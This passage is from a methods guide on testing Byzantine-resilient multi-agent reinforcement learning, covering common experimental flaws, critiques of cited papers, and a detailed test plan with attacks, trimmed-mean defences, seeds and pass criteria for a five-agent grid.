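| The filter knows the true number of adversaries | $F$ always equals the number in the simulation | Fix $F$, then vary the number from zero to $F+1$ |
| There are too few random seeds | The curves show no spread between runs | Use more seeds, and the same ones for every method |
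| The network violates the theorem's condition | Nobody has checked $F$ against each agent's links | Check before training, or present the test as going beyond the theorem |
| Neural networks stand in for linear estimates | The theorem assumes fixed features, but the agents learn theirs | Run a linear version as well |

Good papers have some of these faults too. In their random networks, Wu and colleagues set the filter's limit to the actual number of Byzantine agents. Each of the nine agents was Byzantine with probability 0.2, so about 13% of these networks would contain no adversary. Unless the experimenter redraws those networks, the average "under attack" includes runs without an attack. Their fully connected network also narrowly fails to meet the condition in their theorems.

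The baseline problem is common when researchers introduce a new threat model. For example, Lee and Panagou compared their method for corrupted links with filters designed for corrupted agents. The comparison is useful to someone who has only those filters, but it doesn't show that the new method is the best for corrupted links.

The number of seeds matters because learning curves vary by chance. A filter that makes no difference will still beat plain averaging on every seed one time in eight with three seeds, and one time in 32 with five.

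### A test plan for the five-agent grid

The plan below extends the earlier specification from one stubborn agent to a Byzantine one. It also adds a wall, which lets agent 1 do harm through its actions, something the original grid hardly allowed.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Adversary | Agent 1 may send any messages and follow any policy that eventually settles; it knows the filter and all parameters |
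| Limit | $F=1$ in the whole network |
| Network | Five fully linked agents; six when testing Wu and colleagues' theorems, which five agents don't satisfy |
| Environment | The six-by-six grid, with a wall across the middle and one gap that agent 1 can block; episodes of 20 steps |
| Estimates | Linear first, then neural networks |
| Defences | Trimmed mean of parameters; projection |
| Runs | The four standard runs, plus the one in which the experimenter deletes agent 1's messages |
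| Attacks | Random noise; a constant of 1,000; a selfish stubborn agent; a strategic agent that teaches the negative of the honest reward; different messages to different neighbours; messages optimised against each defence, including values inside the honest range |
| Seeds | Twenty, the same for every run; five others for tuning the attacks and defences |
| Measures | True return of agents 2 to 5, together and separately; disagreement; distance of their predictions from those in the run without agent 1's messages |
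| Extra tests | Two adversaries with $F=1$; agent 1 leaves halfway through training |

The experimenter should also choose a pass mark in advance. Returns on this grid are negative, so it helps to rescale them so that random behaviour scores 0 and the attack-free team scores 1, counting only agents 2 to 5. A defence might pass if it scores within 0.1 of the run without agent 1's messages under every attack, and lowers the score by at most 0.05 when there is no attack. The worst result should decide whether the defence passes, because an average can hide a failure. A defence that scores 0.95 under five attacks and 0.2 under the sixth still averages 0.83.

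The main plan requires 540 training runs for each kind of estimate. If each neural-network run takes 22 hours, one machine would take well over a year to complete the 540 neural-network runs. A faster approach is to run all six attacks with linear estimates and repeat only the two most damaging with neural networks. That requires 220 neural-network runs, or about ten days on twenty machines, but it could miss an attack that only works against neural networks.

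The test with two adversaries also checks whether the attack is strong enough to test the filter. If both adversaries send the same false values, a filter with $F=1$ can discard only one adversary's values, so the trimmed mean should fail. If the team still performs well, the attack is probably too weak, and the results with one adversary are not yet evidence that the filter works.
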